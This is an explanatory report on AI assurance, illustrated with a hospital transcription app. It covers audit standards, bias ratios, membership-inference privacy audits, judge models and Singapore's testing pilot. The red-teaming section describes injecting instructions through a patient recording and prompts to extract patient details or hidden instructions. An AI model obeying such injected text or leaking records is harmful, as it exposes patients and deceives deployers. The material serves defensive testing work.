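# AI assurance: how the risks of AI systems are measured, evaluated and communicated across supply chains

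## What AI assurance is and who takes part

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting the result to people who must decide whether to rely on it. These people may be patients, regulators, insurers or managers at a hospital that is buying software. They usually cannot see how the system works, and the firm that sells it has an incentive to describe it favourably. Assurance should give them more reliable evidence than the sales material does.

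The term "assurance" came from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before people applied it to AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject, divides the work into three steps: measure, evaluate and communicate. Measuring means gathering data on how well a system performs, what it does in different settings and whom it might affect, along with documents that describe its design and management. Evaluating means comparing this evidence with an agreed benchmark, which might come from a technical standard or a regulator's guidance, to work out what risks the system poses. Communicating means presenting the findings in a form other people can use, such as a report, a dashboard, a public statement or, eventually, a certificate.

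In one of the guide's worked examples, a company has built its own AI system to sift job applicants. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures which applicants it passes. The auditor finds that the system favours people who live in a certain area, and evaluates this as possible bias because a home address may stand in for ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor then goes through the findings with the developers, recommends changes and helps to make them.

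Evaluation, the middle step, needs criteria, meaning a stated standard, threshold or claim to judge against. If a test finds that a transcription system gets four words in a hundred wrong, nobody can judge whether that is acceptable until someone has decided how accurate the system must be for its intended use. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The term "evaluation" can be confusing because people who test language models use it for any scored set of tasks or attacks, while in the government's scheme running such a test belongs mostly to the first step.

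### A hospital app and the firms behind it

Many organisations can be involved in a single AI product, such as an app that transcribes doctors' visits and drafts summaries for the patient record. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses an app of this kind as an example. In a slightly longer version of that example, one firm trains the base model, a large language model that can do many tasks. A second firm hosts the model on its own computers and sells access to it. The app maker fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, in this case patient data from two hospitals. A third hospital, which supplied none of the data, buys the finished app. This version involves six organisations, and others may contribute computing power, older datasets or services.

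This way of building AI is fairly new. Early machine learning happened mostly inside single organisations, and often a single researcher took a model from data collection to final test. Shared datasets, and later reusable models, began to spread the work across organisations. According to Hopkins and colleagues, this change sped up after 2022, when businesses found that they could adapt a general-purpose model instead of training their own. The resulting network of organisations is an AI supply chain. "Upstream" means nearer to the origin of the data and models, and "downstream" means nearer to the final use, so the firm that trains the base model is upstream of the app maker, and the buying hospital is downstream of both. Under EU law, the app maker is the "provider" because it places the AI system on the market, and the hospital is the "deployer" because it uses the system in its own work.

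The app could fail in several ways that need different checks. It might mishear patients with some accents more often and leave them with worse records, which is a bias risk. It might copy a stranger's medical history from the fine-tuning data into a summary, which is a privacy risk for patients of the two hospitals that supplied the data, who may never have heard of the app. It might also give a dose of fifty milligrams in a summary when the doctor said fifteen, which is a safety risk. Testers could learn a good deal about accents from sample recordings, but much less about leaks unless they could compare the app's output with the original records. The danger from a wrong dose depends partly on the buying hospital, because a doctor who reads each summary before anyone acts on it may catch the mistake.

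### The relationship borrowed from accounting

Accountants have an established approach for cases where one party makes a claim and another has to rely on it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out this approach for assurance on anything other than past financial results. It involves at least three parties. A responsible party answers for the thing being examined. An assessor, whom accountants call the practitioner, gathers enough suitable evidence to reach a conclusion about whether it meets stated criteria. Intended users then use that conclusion to make decisions. If the app maker claims that its error rate differs by no more than two percentage points between accent groups, the app maker is the responsible party, the two-point limit is the criterion, and the hospital is the user.

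Under the IAASB's standard, the assessor cannot be the responsible party, an intended user or the party that commissions the work. The responsible party can be one of the users, but it cannot be the only one. If nobody else will rely on the report, the assessor must add a statement restricting its use. The standard allows two types of engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone else, often the responsible party, does the measuring and the assessor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the assessor also does the measuring.

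Either way, the assessor must do more than collect figures. The IAASB gives the example of a company's greenhouse gas statement, where an assessor would test the calibration of the monitoring devices but someone who only compiled the statement would not. Similarly, before accepting any error rate for the hospital app, an assessor would check whether the test recordings resemble real consultations and whether the scoring gives enough weight to wrong doses.

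According to ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, a guide from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, either the responsible party or the users may hire the assessor, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. A firm that first gives advice should not design or implement controls that it may later have to assess. By that rule, the auditor in the recruitment example would be a poor choice to provide assurance on the repaired system, because that auditor helps the developers make the changes.

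It is unsettled whether the accountants' pattern is enough for AI. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, says that assessors can apply ISAE 3000 to AI but that it may need further guidance or standards alongside it. Part of the difficulty is knowing who the users are. Mark Cankett of the accounting firm Deloitte remarked in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) that finance has had more than two centuries to work that out. He said those who want comfort about an AI system include its developers, its deployers, the suppliers of its data and the people subject to its outputs. In the hospital, the last group is the patients, who sign no contract with the app maker and may never see a report.

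A second vocabulary, from product standards, sorts checks by who carries them out. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the first party as generally the supplier, the second party as the purchaser or user, and the third party as independent. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, a consultant whom the app maker hires and controls is still doing a first-party check. Consumer groups and regulators that act for users count as second parties rather than third parties, because a third party must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product.

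*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines third parties more loosely, as any individuals outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include people in another department of the app maker, whose work ISO/IEC would class as first-party.

The two vocabularies do not always match. A 2021 roadmap from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, as the Norwegian research centre NorwAI summarises it, equates the first party with the responsible party, the second with the user of assurance and the third with its provider. But if the hospital runs its own accent test before buying, which is a valid second-party check, it is both assessor and user, a combination that the accountants rule out. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for a domestic market worth about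 £1 billion, takes the wider view that developers, deployers and outside firms can all carry out assurance.

Other bodies take part without assessing the app. Standards bodies write criteria, and regulators enforce the law in their sectors. Civil society groups can supply tools, such as the template for assessing the impact of AI in healthcare drawn up by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Certification bodies attest that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, and accreditation bodies attest that the certifiers and testers are competent. In Britain, for example, the British Standards Institution (BSI) certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks bodies such as the BSI.

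### How much confidence a conclusion carries

An assessor can never remove the risk of being wrong, so accountants distinguish two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a mistaken conclusion acceptably low, and then states a positive opinion, such as that a claim "is reasonably stated". For limited assurance, the assessor gathers less evidence, using different or fewer tests or smaller samples, and reports only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the claim is materially wrong. Both phrases come from the model sentences in ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*.

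For the accent claim, a reasonable-assurance assessor might test the app on a large sample of recordings from each accent group, check the scoring by hand and examine the app maker's records of complaints. A limited-assurance assessor might interview the app maker's engineers and rerun a small part of their test. Both would use the same threshold for an error that matters, but the limited-assurance assessor would be more likely to miss such an error.

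Limited assurance also covers a range of confidence levels. The IAASB asks only that it raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", so ICAEW advises assessors to describe in plain English what they did. Limited assurance works well for a company's half-year accounts. The auditor can rely on questions and comparisons because the annual audit has already covered the company's controls, and double-entry bookkeeping provides cross-checks. A carbon footprint that one employee has calculated on a spreadsheet has neither of these safeguards. An error rate reported by an AI developer is probably more like the carbon footprint, since the test may be new, the developer may have designed it, and there may be no results from earlier years for comparison.

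### The main techniques

The UK government lists six assurance techniques as a sample and also mentions performance testing. The list does not include assurance cases. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) that is now under review, describes these as structured claims, arguments and evidence that a system has the qualities it needs.

| Technique | What it does | On the hospital app |
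|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identifies what could go wrong and how serious it would be | Staff list leaks, wrong doses and accent errors, and rank them |
| Impact assessment | Estimates wider effects on people, rights or the environment | The hospital asks how patients who refuse recording would fare |
| Bias audit | Looks for unfair differences in a system's inputs and outputs | An auditor compares error rates by accent |
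| Compliance audit | Reviews adherence to internal policies, regulations and law | A reviewer checks the handling of patient data against privacy law |
| Performance testing | Scores the system on set tasks against a benchmark | Testers count wrong doses in summaries of scripted visits |
| Conformity assessment | Shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements | A certifier checks the app maker against ISO/IEC 42001 |
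| Formal verification | Uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a requirement | Engineers prove that the software cannot file a summary without a doctor's approval |
| Assurance case | Argues from evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use; a "safety case" if the claim is about safety | The app maker argues that doctors will catch wrong doses before they do harm |

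These categories overlap. ISO/IEC, for example, include testing, inspection, certification and accreditation under conformity assessment, and the BSI's Tim McGarr told ICAEW's conference that BSI typically uses that term instead of "assurance". The techniques also differ in how firm their results can be. Other people can reproduce an error rate, whereas an impact assessment relies more on judgement because it deals with matters on which there is little evidence. The UK government expects organisations to combine several techniques, with a smaller set for low-risk uses and a more demanding one for high-risk uses.

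### Where usage differs: audit and assurance

Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the same conference that AI assurance has no fixed definition. The word "audit" causes the most trouble. The UK guidance treats an audit as one of several assurance techniques, but Kim and colleagues distinguish audit from assurance. They say an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and tends to be punitive, determining what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance examines both the outcomes and the processes behind them, continues throughout the system's life, and involves working with the people concerned to reduce the risks. For example, counting accent errors six months after the hospital bought the app would be an audit. Assurance would include asking the app maker before launch how it chose the two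 hospitals for its data, and suggesting that it add one with a different mix of patients.

Audit and assurance overlap. Kim and colleagues themselves call audits a major element of assurance, and they acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for work that covers processes and the whole life of a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These audits would examine decision-making and internal security as well as models, with monitoring that continues as the systems change. Much of that is assurance by Kim and colleagues' definition. Accountants also treat an audit as one kind of assurance, since the full title of ISAE 3000 refers to "assurance engagements other than audits".

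ISO/IEC define an audit as obtaining relevant information about a thing and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets specified requirements. This is the most useful of the definitions because it doesn't specify timing or tone and applies equally to products, processes and management systems. Kim and colleagues say they prefer their own because they want to encourage a proactive and potentially voluntary approach. Their distinction between audit and assurance is best read as advice on how to run an assessment, since much of the work called auditing already fits their description of assurance.

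### Four views of what reliance should rest on

A hospital with a limited budget cannot use every assurance technique fully, and people who work on assurance disagree about which to rely on most. Some favour testing the system, because they see how the app handles recordings and attacks as the most direct evidence of how it will behave in use. Others prefer professional audits, in which trained, independent assessors examine the organisation and its claims against standards. Advocates of participation would start with the people affected, such as patients whose accents the app mishears, and give them a say in what the assessors look for. Those who favour safety cases would have the developer present a full argument that the system is acceptable for its stated use, and have independent reviewers look for flaws in it.

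Most proponents of each view accept the other methods as supplements. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, treat auditing the upstream developer as central, but they include evaluation of its systems in the audit and call for sector-specific and deployment-level checks further down the chain.

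## The view that assurance should rest on tests of the system

People who put tests first base their case on the fact that a well-run organisation can still ship a harmful system. The maker of the hospital transcription app might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, keep a careful list of risks and train its staff well, and the app might still put wrong doses in its summaries. The certificate covers management and gives no error rate. To learn how often the app gets doses wrong, someone has to play it recordings of doctors stating doses and count the mistakes.

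The argument is stronger for AI than for most products. An engineer can estimate from drawings what load a bridge will bear, but nobody can predict from a language model's design documents what it will write. Its behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text, and even its developers find out what it can do by trying it. Good management may make careful testing more likely, but on this view it cannot replace the test results.

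Tests have practical advantages too. A buyer can run the same test on three competing apps. If the supplier of the base model replaces it in March, the app maker can rerun February's test straight away, whereas a yearly audit might come months too late. Testers can also sometimes work without the developer's cooperation. NIST reports that in 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Chinese companies built both models and published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so CAISI could test them without access to either company.

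Besides NIST and CAISI, the bodies that work mainly by measurement include the UK's AI Security Institute, which has run joint evaluations with CAISI, and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. METR, a research group, tests what AI agents can do, and the industry consortium MLCommons builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation promotes testing of finished applications. Their methods are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that was open for comment until the end of March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". By February, an international network of government institutes had reached only a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, according to NIST.

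Actual measurements make it easiest to judge how far to rely on a test. The hospital is concerned about bias, privacy and safety, and each requires a different measurement.

### Bias: what an impact ratio can settle

The usual measure of bias in hiring is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose an AI tool screens job applicants and passes 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The men's selection rate is 40% and the women's is 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

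The four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool fails on these figures. If it had passed three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

A verdict that turns on three people needs a margin of error. Statisticians usually calculate one on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is about

√(1/45 − 1/150 + 1/80 − 1/200) ≈ 0.152.

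The 95% interval, calculated by going 1.96 standard errors to either side of ln 0.75 and converting back, is about 0.56 to 1.01. That range includes both 0.8 and 1. The data are compatible with a tool that passes women at little more than half the men's rate, and also with one that passes both at the same rate. An auditor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", but that finding would offer little reassurance.

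With ten times as many people and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.68 to 0.82. Chance alone is now unlikely to explain the gap, because the interval excludes 1, but it still includes 0.8, so the auditor cannot say with the same confidence that the true ratio is below the four-fifths line. The auditor would need about 21 times the original numbers, or roughly 7,400 applicants, to bring the upper end under 0.8.

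The ratio is less certain when groups are small. Auditors often compute ratios for combinations of sex and race, as New York City's bias-audit law requires. If the tool passed 10 of 25 men and 6 of 20 women from one ethnic group, the ratio would again be 0.75, but the interval would run from about 0.33 to 1.71.

Testing the tool on more applicants would not explain the gap either. The women might have had less experience on average, or the tool might give lower scores for career breaks. Testers can get closer to the cause by duplicating applications, changing only the name or stated gender, and checking whether the scores change. This would detect direct use of the changed detail but miss a penalty for career breaks.

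The threshold has lost official support in the United States. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding them in December, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, the association for human resources staff. According to the commission's abstract for the plan, quoted in the National Law Review, the change would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines. Employers can still face liability for neutral-looking policies that disproportionately harm a protected group, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform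 Guidelines* (2026). An auditor can compute the ratio as easily as before, but now has more need to explain why 0.8 is the threshold used to judge it.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Two other common measures, error rates and calibration, take account of who could do the job, which selection rates do not. Error rates are equal if suitable applicants face the same risk of rejection in every group, and unsuitable applicants have the same chance of passing. Calibration is equal if applicants with the same result are equally likely to be suitable whatever their group, as when a man and a woman both pass.

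When the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that is suitable, a tool generally cannot have both properties, even though both sound like things a fair tool should have. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 applicants and pass 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the unsuitable people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
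| Suitable applicants who pass | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 10 | 16 |
| Share of passes who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are the same in both groups, but a pass is much weaker evidence of suitability in group B, because there are more unsuitable people there for the tool to pass by mistake. To raise the share of passed people in group B who are suitable to 80%, while still passing 16 suitable people, the tool could pass only 4 of the 80 unsuitable ones, an error rate of 5% against 20% in group A. More data would not resolve this conflict, which goes away only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes, apart from trivial cases such as a tool that passes nobody.

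The tool passes 50 people from group A and 32 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.64, so it fails the four-fifths rule despite its equal error rates. An auditor can measure all three quantities, but someone else has to decide which one the tool must be judged on. The base rates are also open to question, since they often come from managers' ratings of past employees.

Supporters of testing can fairly reply that the conflict exists whether or not anyone measures it. By testing the tool, the employer at least learns which kind of unfairness it has and how much.

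### Privacy: an attack as a measuring instrument

Privacy testers act as attackers. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to tell whether a model was trained on it. The answer alone can be sensitive. The hospital app, for example, was fine-tuned on data from two hospitals, so a correct "yes" reveals that the person was a patient at one of them.

The attack works because training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it trains on. A tester can take a patient's note, compute its log-probability under the fine-tuned model, and subtract its log-probability under the base model. The subtraction corrects for sentences that are likely under any model, such as "the patient should rest". If the difference exceeds a threshold, the tester guesses that the note was in the fine-tuning data.

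Testers run this on notes that were in the data to get the true-positive rate (TPR), the share that the attack correctly identifies, and on notes that were not to get the false-positive rate (FPR). They focus mainly on results at very low FPRs, because an attacker who is almost certainly right about a few patients can do more harm than one who is right about everyone slightly more than half the time.

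Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and a training procedure M that includes some randomness. The procedure meets the limit if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Now let S be all the trained models about which the attacker would say "this record was in the data". If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. So

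TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Auditors use this inequality in reverse, to find a lower bound on ε from the results of an attack. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With δ near zero, e^ε must be at least 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20, so ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. This would refute a developer's claim that ε is 1, because an ε of 1 allows a true-positive rate of only about 0.27% at that false-positive rate.

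Sampling error weakens the conclusion somewhat. If the tester used 10,000 records of each kind, the false-positive rate would be based on only ten false positives. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes the usual precaution of replacing the measured false-positive rate with an upper confidence limit and the true-positive rate with a lower one. If the guesses are independent, the one-sided 95% limits are about 0.17% and 1.77%, which reduces the minimum ε from 3 to about 2.3.

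Audits of this kind used to require training a model many times, with and without a given record. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how researchers learned to get enough evidence from a single training run by planting many independent test records, known as canaries, in the data.

### What attacks on language models have found

Models leak much less from their original training than from fine-tuning. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The attack stayed below 0.7 against models trained in the usual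 way, with one pass through the data, but reached about 0.80 against one model after ten passes.

Even when the attack correctly identified a record as training data, the record's text was hard to extract. Of the 1,000 records that the attack flagged most strongly, 713 were in the training data, but the easiest of those to extract would still have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A hospital that cares about both kinds of leak therefore needs a separate test for each.

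Fine-tuning, which the app maker carries out, uses far less data and often goes through it several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, looked only at the places where a fine-tuned model's top guess for the next word was wrong. Even there, fine-tuning tended to raise the probability of the right word if the text was in the training data, so their attack measured how far the increases outweighed the decreases. They tested it on GPT-2, a small older model that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 14.0% of training records, while the best earlier attack identified 1.8%.

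Ignoring sampling error, the inequality gives an ε of at least 4.9 from the newer attack's results and at least 2.9 from the older one's, though both attacks measure the same kind of leak from the same model. An attack can show that a leak is at least a certain size, but a better attack may always find more, so a low score is weak evidence of safety unless the attack was strong.

The fine-tuning method also made a large difference. Ilić and colleagues compared training all of a model's parameters with LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the share of records identified at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2 on news articles, and from 99.0% to 17.6% for the larger Llama-2.

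Adding differential privacy reduces the leak, though the formal guarantee may be too loose to be reassuring. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on text similar to its original training data. The average AUC of their strongest attack fell from 1.00 without protection to 0.78 at an ε of 8. On less similar text, it fell from 0.98 to 0.73. An ε of 8 allows a true-positive rate nearly 3,000 times the false-positive rate, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the guarantee puts no meaningful limit on the true-positive rate. The measured attack is more informative than the proof here, although only the proof covers attacks not yet invented.

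An auditor also has to choose the canaries well. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write 6,000 invented business emails in slightly unusual wording. They mixed a random half into real emails from the energy company Enron, fine-tuned a model on the combined set, and checked whether an attack could distinguish the two halves. Because the split was random, a consistent difference in scores had to come from the training.

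In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues trained a smaller model with a little privacy noise. Some of the new canaries showed leakage above the level the researchers considered worrying, equivalent to a 75% true-positive rate at a 25% false-positive rate. The older types all stayed below that level, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed the problem. The researchers call a good audit result a "necessary but often insufficient condition" for treating a model as private, and recommend formal protection as well.

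### Safety: task tests, red teams and model judges

The simplest safety test is a set of tasks with known answers. For the hospital app, testers could record 1,000 scripted consultations, each with one stated dose, and have a short program compare the dose in each summary with the dose in the script. A benchmark is a test set that many developers share, with agreed scoring.

Exact comparison fails when good answers can take many forms. No simple program can tell whether a summary leaves out something that the next doctor will need. Specialists can, but they are slow and expensive, so testers often give the job to a second language model. They show this "judge" the source text, the summary and the criterion, perhaps with examples of good and bad summaries, and ask for a verdict. Specialists then mark a sample to see how often the judge agrees with them.

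In AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC says that judge models are quick and do not tire, but that they depend heavily on the wording of their instructions and their reasoning can be hard for auditors to check. A judge might also favour output from a model of its own family, although PwC had not observed this in its assessments.

The judge can agree with experts on most summaries even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 summaries contain a wrong dose. A judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the sound summaries will raise about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. The alarms are still useful, since a pharmacist can check 109 summaries more easily than 10,000. But using the number of alarms to calculate the failure rate would overstate it about elevenfold.

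Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. A red team might play the app a recording in which a patient reads out instructions to alter the record, or write prompts to extract another patient's details. People can do this by hand or use another model to produce attacks in bulk. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but the share of attacks that succeed does not estimate how often the app will fail in ordinary use, because few patients try to make it fail. If every attack fails, the result means little unless the reader knows how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried.

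### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the app completes all 1,000 scripted consultations without an error. If the trials are independent and the app's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean about 30 failures a day if the app were used 10,000 times a day.

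Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that an app fails less than once in 10,000 uses would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Practitioners can underestimate such numbers. In an article for the AI Verify Foundation, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts. It actually takes about 92,000, since 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

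The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often doubtful, and that they are independent. If testers make 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 scenarios, and the app tends to handle all versions of a scenario alike, they have closer to 50 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 6%. If the judge misses one failure in five, the upper limit for 1,000 independent trials with no recorded failures rises to about 0.37%.

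Testing can still put a figure on the failure rate, which reading the app maker's policies would not do. But for rare and serious failures, a test of affordable size may leave more risk than a hospital can accept. The hospital would then need another safeguard, such as a doctor who reads each summary.

### Singapore's pilot: testing whole applications

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, tested finished products, whereas much AI testing covers only the base model. The AI Verify Foundation ran the pilot with its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had applications built on language models. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, seven of them only in trial versions or with limited groups of users. Each application had to be tested by a different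 organisation from the one that built or ran it, and the testing had to be technical rather than a review of procedures.

| Tester | Application | What the tester measured or tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly | MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
| Softserve | Changi General Hospital's summaries of medical reports | Whether facts and recommendations matched an expert's |
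| PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Changi Airport's virtual assistant | Thousands of hostile prompts, and simulated travellers with unusual requests |
| AIDX | Synapxe's health chatbot | How well it blocked requests outside its policy |
| PwC | Standard Chartered's drafts of emails to wealthy clients | Invented or contradictory statements, and consistency between drafts |
| Resaro | Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | Whether names, dates and amounts were correct, and the effect of corrupted inputs |
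| Advai | Checkmate's scam and fact checker | Attacks designed around the hand-offs between its steps |
| Vulcan | A manufacturer's internal knowledge bot | Attempts to extract trade secrets and hidden instructions |

Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers. Standard benchmarks helped little with this, because no public test set covers a company's internal documents. Testers used benchmarks in only five of the 17 cases, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. They simulated unusual situations in ten cases, used test data specific to the application in nine and ran red teams in seven, often combining these methods. They used judge models and human reviewers in 13 or 14 cases each.

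The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 reported. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical records for individual patients, needed experts to annotate them before using them in automated tests. Other testers struggled with confidentiality rules, slow connections to the application, or answers that changed when they repeated the same question.

The hospital's application shows why testers wanted to look inside a product as well as at its output. It reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up checks according to clinical guidelines. The obvious test compares the final summary with one that a medical expert has approved. Softserve also compared the extracted facts with the expert's list, and ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree to see what recommendation should follow. If a recommendation is wrong, these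 extra checks can help show whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They also reduced reliance on a judge model because they used ordinary scripts.

The choice of metric caused less obvious problems. A standard score for summaries may give equal weight to every claim in the source, but a summary of a colonoscopy report that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless even if the rest is accurate. Testers also found that "faithfulness" could mean either that the source supports an answer or merely that the source does not contradict it. An invented detail that the source does not mention would pass only under the second definition. The organisers concluded that subject experts have to help define the metrics, label the data, check the automated judges and interpret the results, and that firms underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes.

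The pilot is limited evidence for the tests-first view. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their report gives no pass rate and cannot show whether testing made any application safer. Many of the pairs worked 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers ran only a few hundred cases. Even 300 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. Only three applications used a model to direct a workflow of several steps, so the pilot also provides little evidence about AI agents.

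Participants asked for a scheme to accredit testers and for common standards, so that two testers who examine the same system reach the same result. The work has continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists it as ongoing. Singapore has also published voluntary guidance, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which sets out tests for five risks and advises on how much testing an application needs and what score is good enough.

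## The view that professionals should audit organisations against standards

Participants in Singapore's pilot asked for accredited testers, and supporters of professional audit have a similar concern. If the hospital does not know whether the app's testers were competent, or free to report bad news, it has little reason to trust the error rate they give. Supporters want trained assessors, answerable to a professional body, to examine the developer's organisation against published standards.

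The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) broadly takes this view. So do ICAEW, its American counterpart the AICPA, and BCS, the British professional body for computing. ISO and the BSI publish many of the standards that such assessors would use.

### The case for trained assessors

An app maker may change its model, prompts or data every week, but a test report describes only the version tested. The company's process for approving changes usually lasts much longer, so an assessor who examines it can learn something about future versions.

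Most buyers cannot audit AI systems themselves. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reports that developers rarely let them check whether proprietary software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. In it, Robert Seamans of New York University suggests that independent "AI auditors" could do so. Even with full access, 200 hospitals that bought the same app would each have to run the same checks, whereas one audit could serve them all.

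Supporters also appeal to precedent. Shareholders rely on assessors to check a company's stock, and firms that keep their data in the cloud usually rely on them to check the data centre. These assessors are trained, apply shared criteria and can lose their licences for poor work. Accountants already assess HR platforms, financial systems and cloud storage, and National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* presents AI as the next step.

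Financial auditors make mistakes too, but in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects their audits of listed companies. Journal of Accountancy reports that, in its review of 2025 inspections, the board found significantly fewer cases than in 2024 of firms lacking enough evidence for their opinions. AI assurance in Britain has no professional body to set and uphold standards, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article from techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

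### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Both the app maker and the hospital could apply it.

The app maker would first set the scope, which might include the transcription app but leave out a billing tool. It would then assess the risks, decide how to treat them, and estimate the effects on patients and others. An annex to the standard lists controls on matters such as data quality and information for users, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. It must also carry out an internal audit and have senior managers review the system.

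An accredited certification body then audits the company in two stages, as Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. Stage 1 covers the management system's documents and design, and stage 2 covers how well the system works in practice. At stage 1, for example, the auditor might read a rule that no new base model goes live until staff have rerun the dose test. At stage 2, the auditor might ask for the test records from the last change of model and interview the engineer who approved it. If nobody had run the test, the auditor would record a nonconformity. The company would have to correct a serious nonconformity before certification.

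The certificate lasts for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. On these shorter visits, the auditor samples parts of the system and normally looks at complaints, recent changes and whether the company has fixed earlier problems. To keep the certificate after the third year, the company has to go through a fuller audit again.

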